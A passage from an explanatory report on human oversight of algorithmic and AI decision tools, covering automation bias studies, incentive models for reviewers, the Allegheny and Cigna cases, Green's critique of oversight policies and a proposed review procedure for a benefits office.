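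Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not show judges relying too much on these tools. That conclusion is fair for judges, who have secure jobs and are used to exercising their own judgement, but it is a much weaker guide to how a caseworker with a daily target would use the tools.

### Language models as judges

Unlike a risk score, which predicts one fact about a defendant, a language model can read the whole case and write the decision. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A passenger had been badly hurt in a car accident, and the driver owed her $750,000 for her pain and suffering. Kansas law would cap this at $250,000 and Nebraska law would not, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied.

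Some versions of the case were set in Wyoming, where a fixed rule requires the court to apply the law of the place of the accident. Others were set in South Dakota, where a looser standard calls for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The designers took this to be the state where both people lived. The designers also varied which person seemed more deserving, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

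GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time. The judges gave it in 52 per cent of cases, about what they would have scored by guessing between the two possible answers.

Posner and Saran warn against counting every departure from the expected answer as a mistake. The South Dakota standard gives judges discretion, which they may have used. That defence is much weaker under the Wyoming rule, which leaves little to weigh. Legal realism, a long tradition in legal thought, also holds that judges properly depart from formal rules to reach a just result. On that view, a machine that always followed the rules could stop the law from developing.

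But the judges do not seem to have been seeking justice between these two people, because how deserving each seemed did not affect their decisions. In *Judge AI*, the earlier study of a war-crimes appeal, sympathy did influence human judges, so the realist argument is stronger there. In the accident case, the argument would have to rest on something else, such as a dislike of caps on damages.

The experiment is a strong result for applying settled law to settled facts. The judges and the model received written findings of fact, so neither had to decide whether a witness was lying. The experiment also compared a model alone with judges alone, so it doesn't show what a judge would do with the model's draft. The GPT-4 trial with physicians suggests that a judge with the draft might not match the model's score, and the bail evidence suggests that judges would not simply adopt its answer.

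### Scoring assistance when the answer is partly a value judgement

A biopsy can usually settle whether a woman recalled for tests has cancer. People may disagree about how many false alarms are worth one more cancer found, but they can agree on how many of each there were. No later event shows that a criminal sentence was right. A judge who gives a low-risk offender three years may have misjudged the risk, or may think the crime deserves three years whatever the risk. Researchers see the decision but not everything the judge was trying to achieve, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the omitted payoff problem.

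Even a bail tool that predicts a single outcome can't avoid the question of values. Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants would commit a crime if released. Without the tool, judges detain 40 people, of whom 15 would have committed a crime. With it, they detain 30, of whom 14 would have:

| | Detained needlessly | Released and committed a crime |
|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 25 | 15 |
| Judges with the tool | 16 | 16 |

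Errors fall from 40 to 32, but the decisions are better only if one extra crime is less bad than nine needless detentions. Some people would say it is worse if the crime is violent. Similarly, in the Virginia simulation, following the tool consistently would have meant fewer people in prison, shorter sentences and slightly more reoffending. That was roughly what the legislature had wanted, so by its standard the tool would have been a success, but a judge with stricter views could call the same result a failure.

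Researchers can still measure parts of such a decision. They can test whether a tool makes judges' predictions more accurate and whether it leads different judges to treat the same file more alike. Greater consistency has some value for defendants, but judges can be consistently wrong. For the part that depends on values, an agency could ask several experienced decision-makers what range of outcomes they would accept as reasonable in a given case, then check how often assisted decisions fall outside it. This would identify the worst decisions without assuming that there is one right answer.

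If an agency can't say what would make a decision better, it can't show that a machine decides better, which is a reason to automate less. It can still use the machine for narrower questions with checkable answers, such as how many previous convictions someone has. Solove and Matsumi's warning applies even then, because a precise risk figure may draw attention away from the purpose of the sentence.

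### When assistance turns into automation

An arrangement can move up the scale of machine authority without anyone changing the rules. A hospital introduces AI advice and gives radiologists ten minutes per scan. Reading gets faster, the hospital leaves vacancies unfilled, and two years later the radiologists still formally make the decisions, but they have three minutes per scan and have lost some practice at reading unaided. An "information only" tool can gain authority in the same way if it shows a recruiter only 20 of 400 applications, because the recruiter can't choose someone they never see.

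How often people agree with the machine is a poor guide to whether this has happened. If software is right 98 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it in 98 per cent of cases, but so would someone who overrode one case in fifty at random. They differ in which cases they override. In the break-even rule, the reviewer's catch rate *d* has to be clearly higher than the rate of wrong overrides *f*. If the two rates are equal, the reviewer's decisions to override are unrelated to whether the machine is right.

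Often disagreeing with the machine doesn't prove that someone is exercising judgement either. Angelova and colleagues found that most judges' overrides in bail cases were no better than random ones. The defendants in those cases gained little from having a person decide, and some would have done better with an automated decision and a good appeal process.

Fixed limits can slow the drift. One is the rule that at least one radiologist reads every scan, although it only works if the radiologist has enough time. An agency can set a minimum time per case, have reviewers decide some cases without the machine's help, and allow cuts in review staff only if new measurements of *d* and *f* support them. If it lacks the resources for these measures, it should treat the decision as automated, tell the people affected that a machine made it, and assign the reviewers to appeals.

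## Setting up review so that people catch machine errors

A reviewer with enough time can still approve a wrong refusal. Automation bias produces errors of commission and errors of omission, according to the standard definition quoted in the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet*. A caseworker makes an error of commission by refusing a valid claim because the software recommended refusal, and an error of omission by missing a forged payslip because the software didn't flag it. In both cases the caseworker relied on the software's cues instead of looking for evidence. *Check the box!*, a study of software that preselects job applicants, found that the quality of people's decisions depended on how intensively they verified its output. People skip this checking for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not address another.

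### An answer already on the screen

Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. All of them could see the image and could have rated it without help. The product was simulated and wrong far more often than a hospital would accept, so the size of the effect may differ in a real clinic.

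The obvious remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. A reviewer who has already written "entitled" will at least notice if the software gives a different answer. There is much less evidence for this remedy than for the problem. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, which surveys earlier reviews, found that those reviews mostly recommended remedies without assessing whether they worked. It does mention one experiment on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a case before they can accept advice on it.

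The remedy can also overcorrect, as in the earlier experiment on reoffending, where people rarely changed a prediction they had already made. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. Seeing the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, but contextual information about the patient did help. They also treated the prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came partly from the same image.

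People sometimes follow a machine too readily and sometimes not readily enough, and both can happen in the same task. Agarwal and colleagues found in a fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, yet still gave the prediction less weight than it deserved. Hiding the prediction until the person has decided should protect their effort, but it won't make them take good advice. For that, a disagreement has to lead to further work. If a caseworker has entered a monthly income of $900 and the software has $1,400, the screen could show both figures beside the payslip and require the caseworker to mark which is right. An office that can't have someone judge every file independently in full could ask for just the two or three facts on which the decision depends.

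### Errors too rare to look for

Better software can make it harder to keep reviewers attentive. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. In their 2025 model, an organisation wants a person to check a machine's work but can't see how hard the person is checking.

Suppose that checking a file properly takes a reviewer $2 worth of effort and always reveals any error, and that the agency pays a bonus for every decision that turns out to be correct. If the software is wrong in one case in ten, checking raises the reviewer's chance of a bonus by 10 percentage points, so a $20 bonus makes checking worth the effort. If the software is wrong in one case in a hundred, the bonus has to be $200. Because almost every decision is correct even without checking, the reviewer collects the $200 on nearly every file, including unopened ones,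 and the agency pays about $200 a file for $2 worth of checking.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a more general version. In the terms of the break-even rule, the catch rate *d* now depends on the reviewer's effort *a*. With a machine error rate of *e*, the share of correct decisions is

1 − e(1 − d(a)).

If effort costs the reviewer c(a) and each correct decision pays R, the reviewer will increase effort until one more unit costs as much as it earns:

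R × e × d′(a) = c′(a).

Here d′(a) is the extra share of errors that a little more effort would catch, and c′(a) is the cost of that effort. When *e* falls by half, R has to double to keep the effort the same. Yin and colleagues prove that more sophisticated bonuses don't solve the problem if they depend only on whether the final decisions are correct. Their proof covers bonuses based on random spot checks and on a reviewer's agreement with colleagues.

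According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, an organisation in this position might sensibly delay using better software, choose a less reliable product that keeps people alert, or drop the reviewers and accept occasional failures. The summary also recommends software that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. Selective review has a similar effect. In the earlier example, it raised the share of reviewed decisions that were wrong from 2 to 12 per cent. If a check costs $2 and finds every error, the necessary bonus falls from $100 to about $17.

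The agency could also pay only for confirmed corrections. If one file in a hundred has an error, it would pay $200 for each error found, or $2 a file on average. But it would then have to determine whether the reviewer or the machine was right every time a reviewer changed an output, and reviewers would have a reason to change outputs that were probably correct.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. The agency gives the reviewer a wrong output in, say, 5 per cent of files and pays $40 for each planted error the reviewer corrects. Checking a file then earns the reviewer $2 on average, however accurate the software is. Planted errors must look like real ones, because a reviewer who can recognise them will check only those. The agency can, for example, reuse past software errors that somebody corrected. A benefits office should plant them in copies of closed files, so that no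 claimant waits while staff deal with a fake refusal.

The model assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, and that they never change a correct output to a wrong one. In practice, many caseworkers care what happens to claimants, and many public employers can't pay bonuses. But checking a hundred files to find one mistake brings little reward, financial or otherwise, and the Wharton summary warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when a machine rarely fails. An office without bonuses can still count the planted errors reviewers catch towards their appraisals and tell them promptly which ones they found. It should also stop setting targets for files closed per day, because careful checking makes them harder to meet.

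### Trusting a machine that is strict

Even an obvious error can survive review if people believe that a machine made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers also saw a list of which of the five answers were correct, so the right mark was easy to work out. The proposed mark was either too harsh, because four answers were correct and the student deserved 8, or too lenient, because one was correct and the student deserved 2. Half the teachers read that a colleague had proposed the mark, and half that an AI system had. All the teachers then gave their own mark.

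A teacher who left the harsh mark unchanged would be 3 points away from the fair one. Teachers who thought a colleague had set it ended up 1.39 points away on average, so they corrected more than half of the error. When the mark was labelled as coming from an AI, the gap was about 0.30 points (22 per cent) larger after adjusting for differences between the teachers, and 0.20 points (about 14 per cent) larger in the unadjusted averages. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

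The teachers had all the information they needed, so a lack of information can't explain the result. They also had little at stake, since the survey involved one imaginary student and a €0.50 donation to charity for completing it. A teacher marking a real pupil might check more carefully, or less carefully if tired.

Goulas and colleagues think that teachers took strictness as a sign of competence. In their statistical analysis, beliefs about the marker's ability accounted for about 73 per cent of the effect of the AI label on harsh marks. This explanation is less secure than the main result, because the researchers asked about ability only after the teachers had given their marks, and teachers on average rated the AI as less able than a colleague. The label's effect was larger among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences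 between groups were uncertain. An agency should at least not assume that the staff who are keenest on software will review its decisions most carefully.

A benefits refusal is a strict output, so if caseworkers react as the teachers did, they will be more likely to let a wrong refusal stand when it comes from software than when it comes from a colleague. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that telling people AI can be wrong isn't enough, and that training has to show them "how and when their judgment is likely to go astray". Her team is still developing such a course. A benefits office could also try showing reviewers the discrepancy the software found, such as wages missing from a form, without the word "refuse". That would remove the impression of strictness but might not remove the deference.

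### What AI help did to expert readings of knee scans

Specialist knowledge gives some, but not full, protection, as the mammography experiment showed. Researchers in Beijing had 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals check the same 200 knee MRI scans for ruptures of the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee. Each clinician read the scans twice, 14 days apart and in random order, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without.

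| Clinicians | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Seconds per scan, alone and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports medicine experts | 96.5% | 98.2% | 8.8 and 8.4 |
| Sports medicine trainees | 89.8% | 96.2% | 14.9 and 10.3 |
| Other orthopaedic clinicians | 79.0% | 95.5% | 16.1 and 8.9 |
| All | 87.2% | 96.4% | 14.0 and 9.4 |

With the AI's help, the clinicians made 290 errors in 8,000 readings. In 132 of these (45.5 per cent), the AI was wrong and the clinician had read the scan correctly without it. The researchers counted these 132 errors as automation bias.

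The AI helped more often than it harmed, despite the 45.5 per cent figure. It corrected clinicians in 833 readings and misled them in 132. The published breakdown also implies that the AI alone was right about 91 per cent of the time, so the clinicians and the AI did better together than either did alone (synergy). When the AI was wrong and the clinician would have been right, the clinician followed it about a quarter of the time, which is a more useful figure for someone organising review. That figure may be a little high. In about 64 readings, clinicians changed a wrong answer to a right one although the AI was wrong, which suggests that some answers on difficult scans changed by chance.

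The clinicians had already received several of the usual safeguards. Before the test, the researchers showed them examples of the AI's mistakes and told them not to rely on it completely. The screen displayed how confident the AI was in each diagnosis. Thomas Dratsch, who led the mammography experiment, also suggests displaying confidence in an article by RSNA, a society of radiologists, along with teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable. The safeguards in the knee study may have helped, since it had no comparison group without them, but they did not eliminate the problem. When the researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, all denied that the AI had misled them, so an agency can't find out whether its reviewers have automation bias by asking them.

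The researchers proposed hiding the AI's diagnosis wherever it was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. This was mostly in a middle range where the AI was unsure and clinicians did worse with it than without it. They estimated that hiding those diagnoses would reduce automation bias by 41.7 per cent, based on the answers the same clinicians had given unaided. Nobody has tested the rule on new clinicians. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation of similar rules, found that hiding advice helped when the person was better than the machine, but showing all of it worked better when the machine was better. A benefits office could apply this by type of claim. If its software handles wages well but does worse than caseworkers on self-employed income, reviewers of self-employed claims should get the documents without a recommendation.

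### Too little information, time or authority

Some reviewers miss errors because the organisation has made the job impossible. Most of the EDPS's conditions for effective oversight concern ordinary management: healthy and fair working conditions, enough time for each review, training and support, a usable interface and understandable decisions. Reviewers also need expertise, real authority to override the system and "fitting intentions", meaning that they want to do the job properly. Meeting one condition doesn't make up for missing another, so a reviewer needs both enough time to notice that a claimant was wrongly refused and the authority to change the decision.

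In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had people with backgrounds in psychology and computer science check an AI's marking of student answers. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on the AI's weak spots or on borderline cases. Some preferred answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which is a good reason for the office to choose the cases instead of the reviewer. Participants also wanted to know exactly what their role was, how the AI reached its marks, whether their work contributed anything, and what other reviewers thought.

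Over a longer period, boredom and doubt about the point of the work become bigger problems. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant and wrote feedback on its answers. The tutors had plenty of freedom and a tolerable workload, but they found the task repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. For most of the term it didn't, because the lecturer wanted to assess the quality of the feedback before changing the assistant.

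The researchers then added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to look at, which made the work more interesting, and a feature for sharing examples, which gave them a sense of working with colleagues. The tutors still doubted whether their feedback mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can remove this doubt, because the organisation has to act on what overseers report and tell them the result. The study involved eight tutors reviewing a statistics course, a very different setting from a benefits office, but caseworkers who correct the same software fault every week and never hear back have much the same problem.

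### Reviewers who did catch the errors

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. If the tool put a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, staff could skip the investigation only with a supervisor's approval. A fault sometimes made the tool's database queries return zeros in place of a family's real history, so staff saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and checked what the staff had done (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020).

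When the displayed score was 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of the reports whose score should have been higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. Their suspicions were usually right. Social workers who visited these families opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, and for 15 per cent of the others.

The staff did take the tool into account. Before it arrived, they investigated 58 per cent of the reports that it would have scored at 18 or above for removal, and afterwards 71 per cent. But they were worse at spotting scores that were too high, which could send an investigator to a family unnecessarily, than scores that were too low, which could leave a child in danger. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports that the tool marked as needing a supervisor's approval to drop, and 57 per cent of those it had marked by mistake. Below the top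 of the scale, they did not clearly distinguish inflated scores from correct ones. Most of the scoring errors were small, and the recalculated score is only a prediction too.

In a second example, radiologists at Northwell, a US hospital group, read 32,501 chest scans with an AI tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. They agreed with the tool 98 per cent of the time. Specialists then reviewed the scans on which the two disagreed, and found the radiologists right in 88.7 per cent and the AI right in 11.3 per cent, according to the trade publication DOTmed. *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, an earlier AuntMinnie article on the study, gives the AI's share as 23 per cent. On either figure, the radiologists' overrides were far better than those of most judges in the bail study.

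We can't tell from these results how many of the tool's errors the radiologists missed, because the specialists reviewed only the disagreements. If a radiologist and the tool both overlooked a clot, the scan counted as an agreement. However, radiologists found 15 per cent of the confirmed embolisms after the tool had missed them, so they can't have been waiting for it to flag something.

Both groups had evidence that the machine's mistake had not affected. The hotline staff had heard the call and could look up the family's correct history in the county's records, and the radiologists had the scan. That evidence was necessary but can't be the whole explanation, since the teachers had the students' answers and the mammography readers had the images, too.

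The hotline staff and the radiologists also knew how to do the job without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues emphasise that the hotline staff had learned to make these decisions before the score existed, had time to inspect the records and were free to disagree, and ask whether people hired later would do as well. The form of the output may also have helped. A risk score isn't a recommendation, so the hotline staff still had to decide whether to investigate, whereas the mammography readers could copy the suggested rating. The errors were also often ones a person could see. A family with a long history in one system and zeros in another is a distinctive machine error, easier to spot than a slightly wrong rating. Nobody varied these features one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

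Such conditions may not last. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that was introducing a tool to flag embolisms. At first the radiologists rejected 30 per cent of its flags. By the second year they rejected 12 per cent, and each was reading nearly twice as many scans a month. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others almost none. The overall decline may mean that radiologists learned the tool was usually right, or that they stopped looking as hard. A hospital could find out which by having specialists review a sample of both accepted and rejected flags.

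### The reviewer's job in a benefits office

Suppose an office receives 10,000 benefit claims a month, and its software may grant a claim but not refuse one. The software grants 9,000 and refers the other 1,000 to human reviewers. None of the studies above covered benefit refusals, so the numbers in this specification are a starting point for a pilot.

**Caseload.** Each month the reviewers' queue contains the 1,000 referred claims, 200 that the software would have granted, and copies of 60 closed files with planted errors. Nothing on the screen distinguishes them. A reviewer spends five hours a day on files and the rest on calls, training and discussing difficult cases with colleagues. At 25 minutes a file, that is 12 files a day, or 240 in a month of 20 working days. The 1,260 files therefore need six reviewers, with a little spare capacity to cover leave. Each reviewer will see about ten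 planted errors a month.

The office should get its own figure for minutes per case by timing experienced caseworkers as they decide similar files without software. The 25 minutes is an average, so a reviewer may spend an hour on one file and ten minutes on another. If more claims arrive, the office hires someone or accepts a longer queue, but does not shorten the reviews. With this much time set aside for review, the software saves time only on the 8,800 claims it grants without a person, not on the files in the queue.

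The reviewer sees the application, the original payslips and letters, and each official record with its source and date. A summary may help the reviewer find things but can't replace the documents. The reviewer can phone the claimant or an employer. The software's recommendation is hidden at first, and it stays hidden throughout for types of claim where the software does worse than caseworkers.

**Order of steps.**

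1. The reviewer reads the documents and enters the facts that decide the claim, such as who lives in the household and what they earned in the month in question.
2. The reviewer records a provisional answer (grant, refuse or get more information) with a one-line reason.
3. The screen shows the software's output, the data behind it and any difference from the facts the reviewer entered.
4. If they differ, the reviewer goes back to the source document and records which figure is right. If both point to refusal, the reviewer looks once more for the fact that would most easily change the result, because nobody else will catch an error that both have made.
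5. Before refusing, the reviewer tells the claimant what the problem is and gives them a chance to answer. The reviewer then makes the final decision.

**Power to refuse the software's output.** The reviewer can reject the output without anyone's permission, and writes a reason of the same length whether they accept or reject it. Allegheny's staff overrode high scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval, so requiring a second signature doesn't necessarily stop people from disagreeing with the software. But if the office wants a second signature, it should require one for refusing a benefit, whether the software or the reviewer proposed the refusal, and not for disagreeing with the software. The reviewer can also put a file on hold. If the deadline passes, the claim stays open and the manager has to explain the delay, because an automatic refusal would decide the claim without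 a reviewer. When a reviewer finds the same fault in several files, they can suspend that type of output until an analyst has looked at it.

**Training and feedback.** New caseworkers decide files without the software for their first three months, and everyone does so for one day a month after that. Reviewers learn within a day whether they caught a planted error. Every two weeks, they meet the software's maintainers, who must report what they did about each fault the reviewers found.

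## Testing whether oversight works, and who answers when it fails

The benefits office now has trained reviewers with 25 minutes a file and the power to reject what the software recommends. It still doesn't know how many wrong refusals they let through. Six kinds of evidence can help:

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | The share of known errors that reviewers catch | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
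| Time per case | That nobody can have read the file | Whether a slow reviewer was paying attention |
| Override rate | Sudden changes, and reviewers who never disagree | Whether the overrides were right |
| Accuracy of overrides | Whether overrides remove more errors than they add | Errors that reviewers accepted |
| Blind re-decision of a sample | Errors that both the software and the reviewer made | Rare errors, unless the sample is large |
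| Outcomes on appeal | Errors that claimants noticed and could prove | Errors affecting people who did not appeal |

### Planted errors

Bombs and guns hardly ever turn up in passengers' bags, so airports have for years used a system called threat image projection, which plants pre-recorded X-ray images of these weapons in the images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many countries require the system and that it also helps to identify screeners who miss too many threats. The US Transportation Security Administration used the results to shape its training, according to its *Threat Image Projection*.

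Screeners' results on projected images seem to reflect real detection ability. At one European airport, these results predicted how well screeners did when testers tried to smuggle prohibited items past them. About 100 images per screener gave a fairly reliable score, as long as the images were hard enough. But screeners in the study by Riz à Porta and colleagues found visible flaws in 24 per cent of the projected images they rated, which could give the test away.

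Suppose a benefits reviewer catches 30 of 100 planted errors. With p as the observed catch rate and n as the number of planted errors, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is

p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.30 ± 1.96√(0.30 × 0.70/100) ≈ 0.30 ± 0.09,

or 21 to 39 per cent. Even at the top of that range, the reviewer misses about six errors in ten. If the software made 200 errors in this reviewer's files and the planted errors were typical of them, between 122 and 158 would get through. The office can safely reject any claim that this reviewer catches most errors.

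Planting errors may not settle whether the review does more good than harm. In the earlier example, the break-even catch rate with the older software was 31 per cent, which is inside the interval. The office would need more than 4,500 planted errors to distinguish a catch rate of 30 per cent from one of 31 per cent. With the better software, the break-even rate was 98 per cent, and 100 planted errors are enough to show that this reviewer falls short.

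One reviewer's results for a single month are much less informative. A reviewer who catches three of ten planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 11 to 60 per cent, so the office shouldn't discipline anyone over one bad month. Combining the results of all six reviewers gives a useful estimate sooner, but only for the team as a whole.

Planted errors also can't show how often reviewers override correct outputs, since a reviewer who rejected every output would catch all 100. To measure that, the office needs to include files whose outputs experts have confirmed as correct, and count how often reviewers change those outputs. An office that reuses old software errors can only plant the ones somebody found. Errors that nobody found are probably harder to spot, so the measured catch rate is likely to be too high.

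### Time per case, and the Cigna records

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the American health insurer Cigna refused certain claims. Cigna had a list, known as PXDX, of the tests and treatments it accepted for each diagnosis. Software flagged claims that did not match the list, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. According to internal records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

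That adds up to 100 hours of work. At five minutes a claim, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of nearly 80 doctors employed full time for those two months. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that period. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a lawsuit that followed, it said in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate and that PXDX was designed to speed up approvals. It said its doctors could work quickly because they relied on coverage policies based on published research. According to Cigna, they looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

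Checking one code against one policy is quicker than reading a medical history, but it still takes longer than 1.2 seconds. If the figure is right, the doctors can't have exercised medical judgement on most of these claims. The denials may still have been correct. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said it cheaply identified claims that the company had a right to refuse. Time records can show that a review didn't happen, but someone has to examine the claims to find out what a review would have changed.

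The records also showed that Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had handled. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It added the test after a presentation estimated that doing so would lead to 17,800 more denials a year, save about $2.4 million and "create a negative customer experience".

In March 2025, federal judge Dale Drozd in California allowed part of the lawsuit to go ahead. The plaintiffs' health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using the algorithm. Drozd held that the plan's wording did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He dismissed other claims, including those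 for the unpaid benefits.

The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge asks only whether the allegations state a plausible case, and no trial has tested the 1.2-second figure. In August 2026, the two sides proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

Long review times prove much less than short ones, because a file can stay open on a screen while the reviewer does something else. Averages can also mislead, since a reviewer could average 25 minutes a file by spending two hours on some and ten seconds on the rest. The office should therefore count the reviews that were too short for anyone to have read the documents.

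### Override rates and the accuracy of overrides

In the notation of the break-even rule (machine error rate *e*, catch rate *d*, rate of wrong overrides *f*), the override rate is

de + f(1 − e).

Very different values of *e*, *d* and *f* can produce the same result. In each row of this table, a reviewer checks 10,000 outputs and overrides 1 per cent of them:

| Machine and reviewer | Machine errors | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors left |
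|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent machine, careful reviewer | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor machine, inattentive reviewer who catches only the obvious errors | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Excellent machine, reviewer who overrides at random | 100 | 1 | 99 | 198 |

A manager who sees only the 1 per cent can't tell these reviewers apart. Setting a target for overrides would make this worse, because the easiest way to meet it is to override at random.

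The override rate is still worth recording. If the office assigns files at random and one reviewer overrides 6 per cent while another overrides none, at least one of them needs a closer look. The office should also break the figures down by group. American judges have often been harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score, a pattern that an overall rate would not show.

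To find out whether overrides are right, the office can give experts a sample of the disputed files without telling them which answer came from the software. When the only options are to grant or refuse, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so overrides reduce the number of errors if more than half are right. If an uncaught error does five times as much harm as a wrong override, the earlier one-in-six threshold applies instead. The office can apply this test without knowing *e*, *d* or *f*. If experts agree with 120 of 200 sampled overrides, the interval runs from 53 to 67 per cent, so the overrides are probably reducing errors. The Northwell radiologists were right in 88.7 per cent of their disagreements with the software, well above both thresholds.

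But so would the inattentive reviewer in the table. All 100 of that reviewer's overrides were right, and 900 errors still reached claimants.

### Deciding a sample of claims again

To find real errors that the software and the reviewer both missed, experienced caseworkers have to decide some claims again from the original documents, without seeing the software's output or the first decision. If they reach a different result, another caseworker settles the matter. The office must also keep the software's original output, or it can't tell whether the reviewer improved on it.

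This takes a lot of work because errors are rare. If 2 per cent of final decisions are wrong, a random sample of 400 will contain about eight errors. The office could conclude from those that the true error rate is somewhere between 1 and 4 per cent, but it would learn almost nothing about which kinds of error its reviewers miss. It can learn more by checking more of the claims where a mistake would do the most harm. For example, it could re-decide one refusal in five and one grant in 100, then count each wrong refusal it finds as five and each wrong grant as 100 when estimating the total.

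Some of the people who re-decide claims should come from outside the office, because colleagues can make the same mistakes. If everyone in the office misreads the rule on self-employed income, the second decision will repeat the error in the first.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all 41 share two flaws.

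One problem is that people can't do what oversight policies ask of them. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than staff do, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The usual remedies often disappoint. Explanations, for instance, can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

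The other flaw is that a reviewer's presence makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, but allowed judges to use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the tool. Green finds this circular, because a tool that improves sentencing has to change some sentences, and there is no reason to use one that never does.

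Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) call this use of a human's presence "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in a paper of that name. They want anyone who advertises a "human in the loop" to say what effect that person has and what work supports the claim. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes a hypothetical hospital where doctors approve treatment plans from a program called DocBot. Patients may trust the plans more because a doctor approved them, even if the doctors never improve one.

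Green's claim that people are unable to oversee algorithms is too strong if it covers every setting. Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's hotline staff caught many faulty scores. Where the law requires a person to decide, the fair comparison is between that person's decisions with and without the software, and they are usually better with it. Green's claim that oversight gives false reassurance applies whenever nobody has checked whether reviewers catch errors, even if some of them do.

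Green would replace these policies with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for a high-stakes decision, an agency would have to justify it in writing. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be prohibited no matter how accurate the software became. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could mostly run by itself if the decision needs little discretion. People would decide without the algorithm if it is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion. In cases between these two, people would also decide alone unless tests showed that the algorithm helped them.

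Those tests would start with lay people in a laboratory, because that is quick and cheap, and continue with the staff who would use the system. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring the system afterwards. Then the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish a proposal, take comments and explain their responses.

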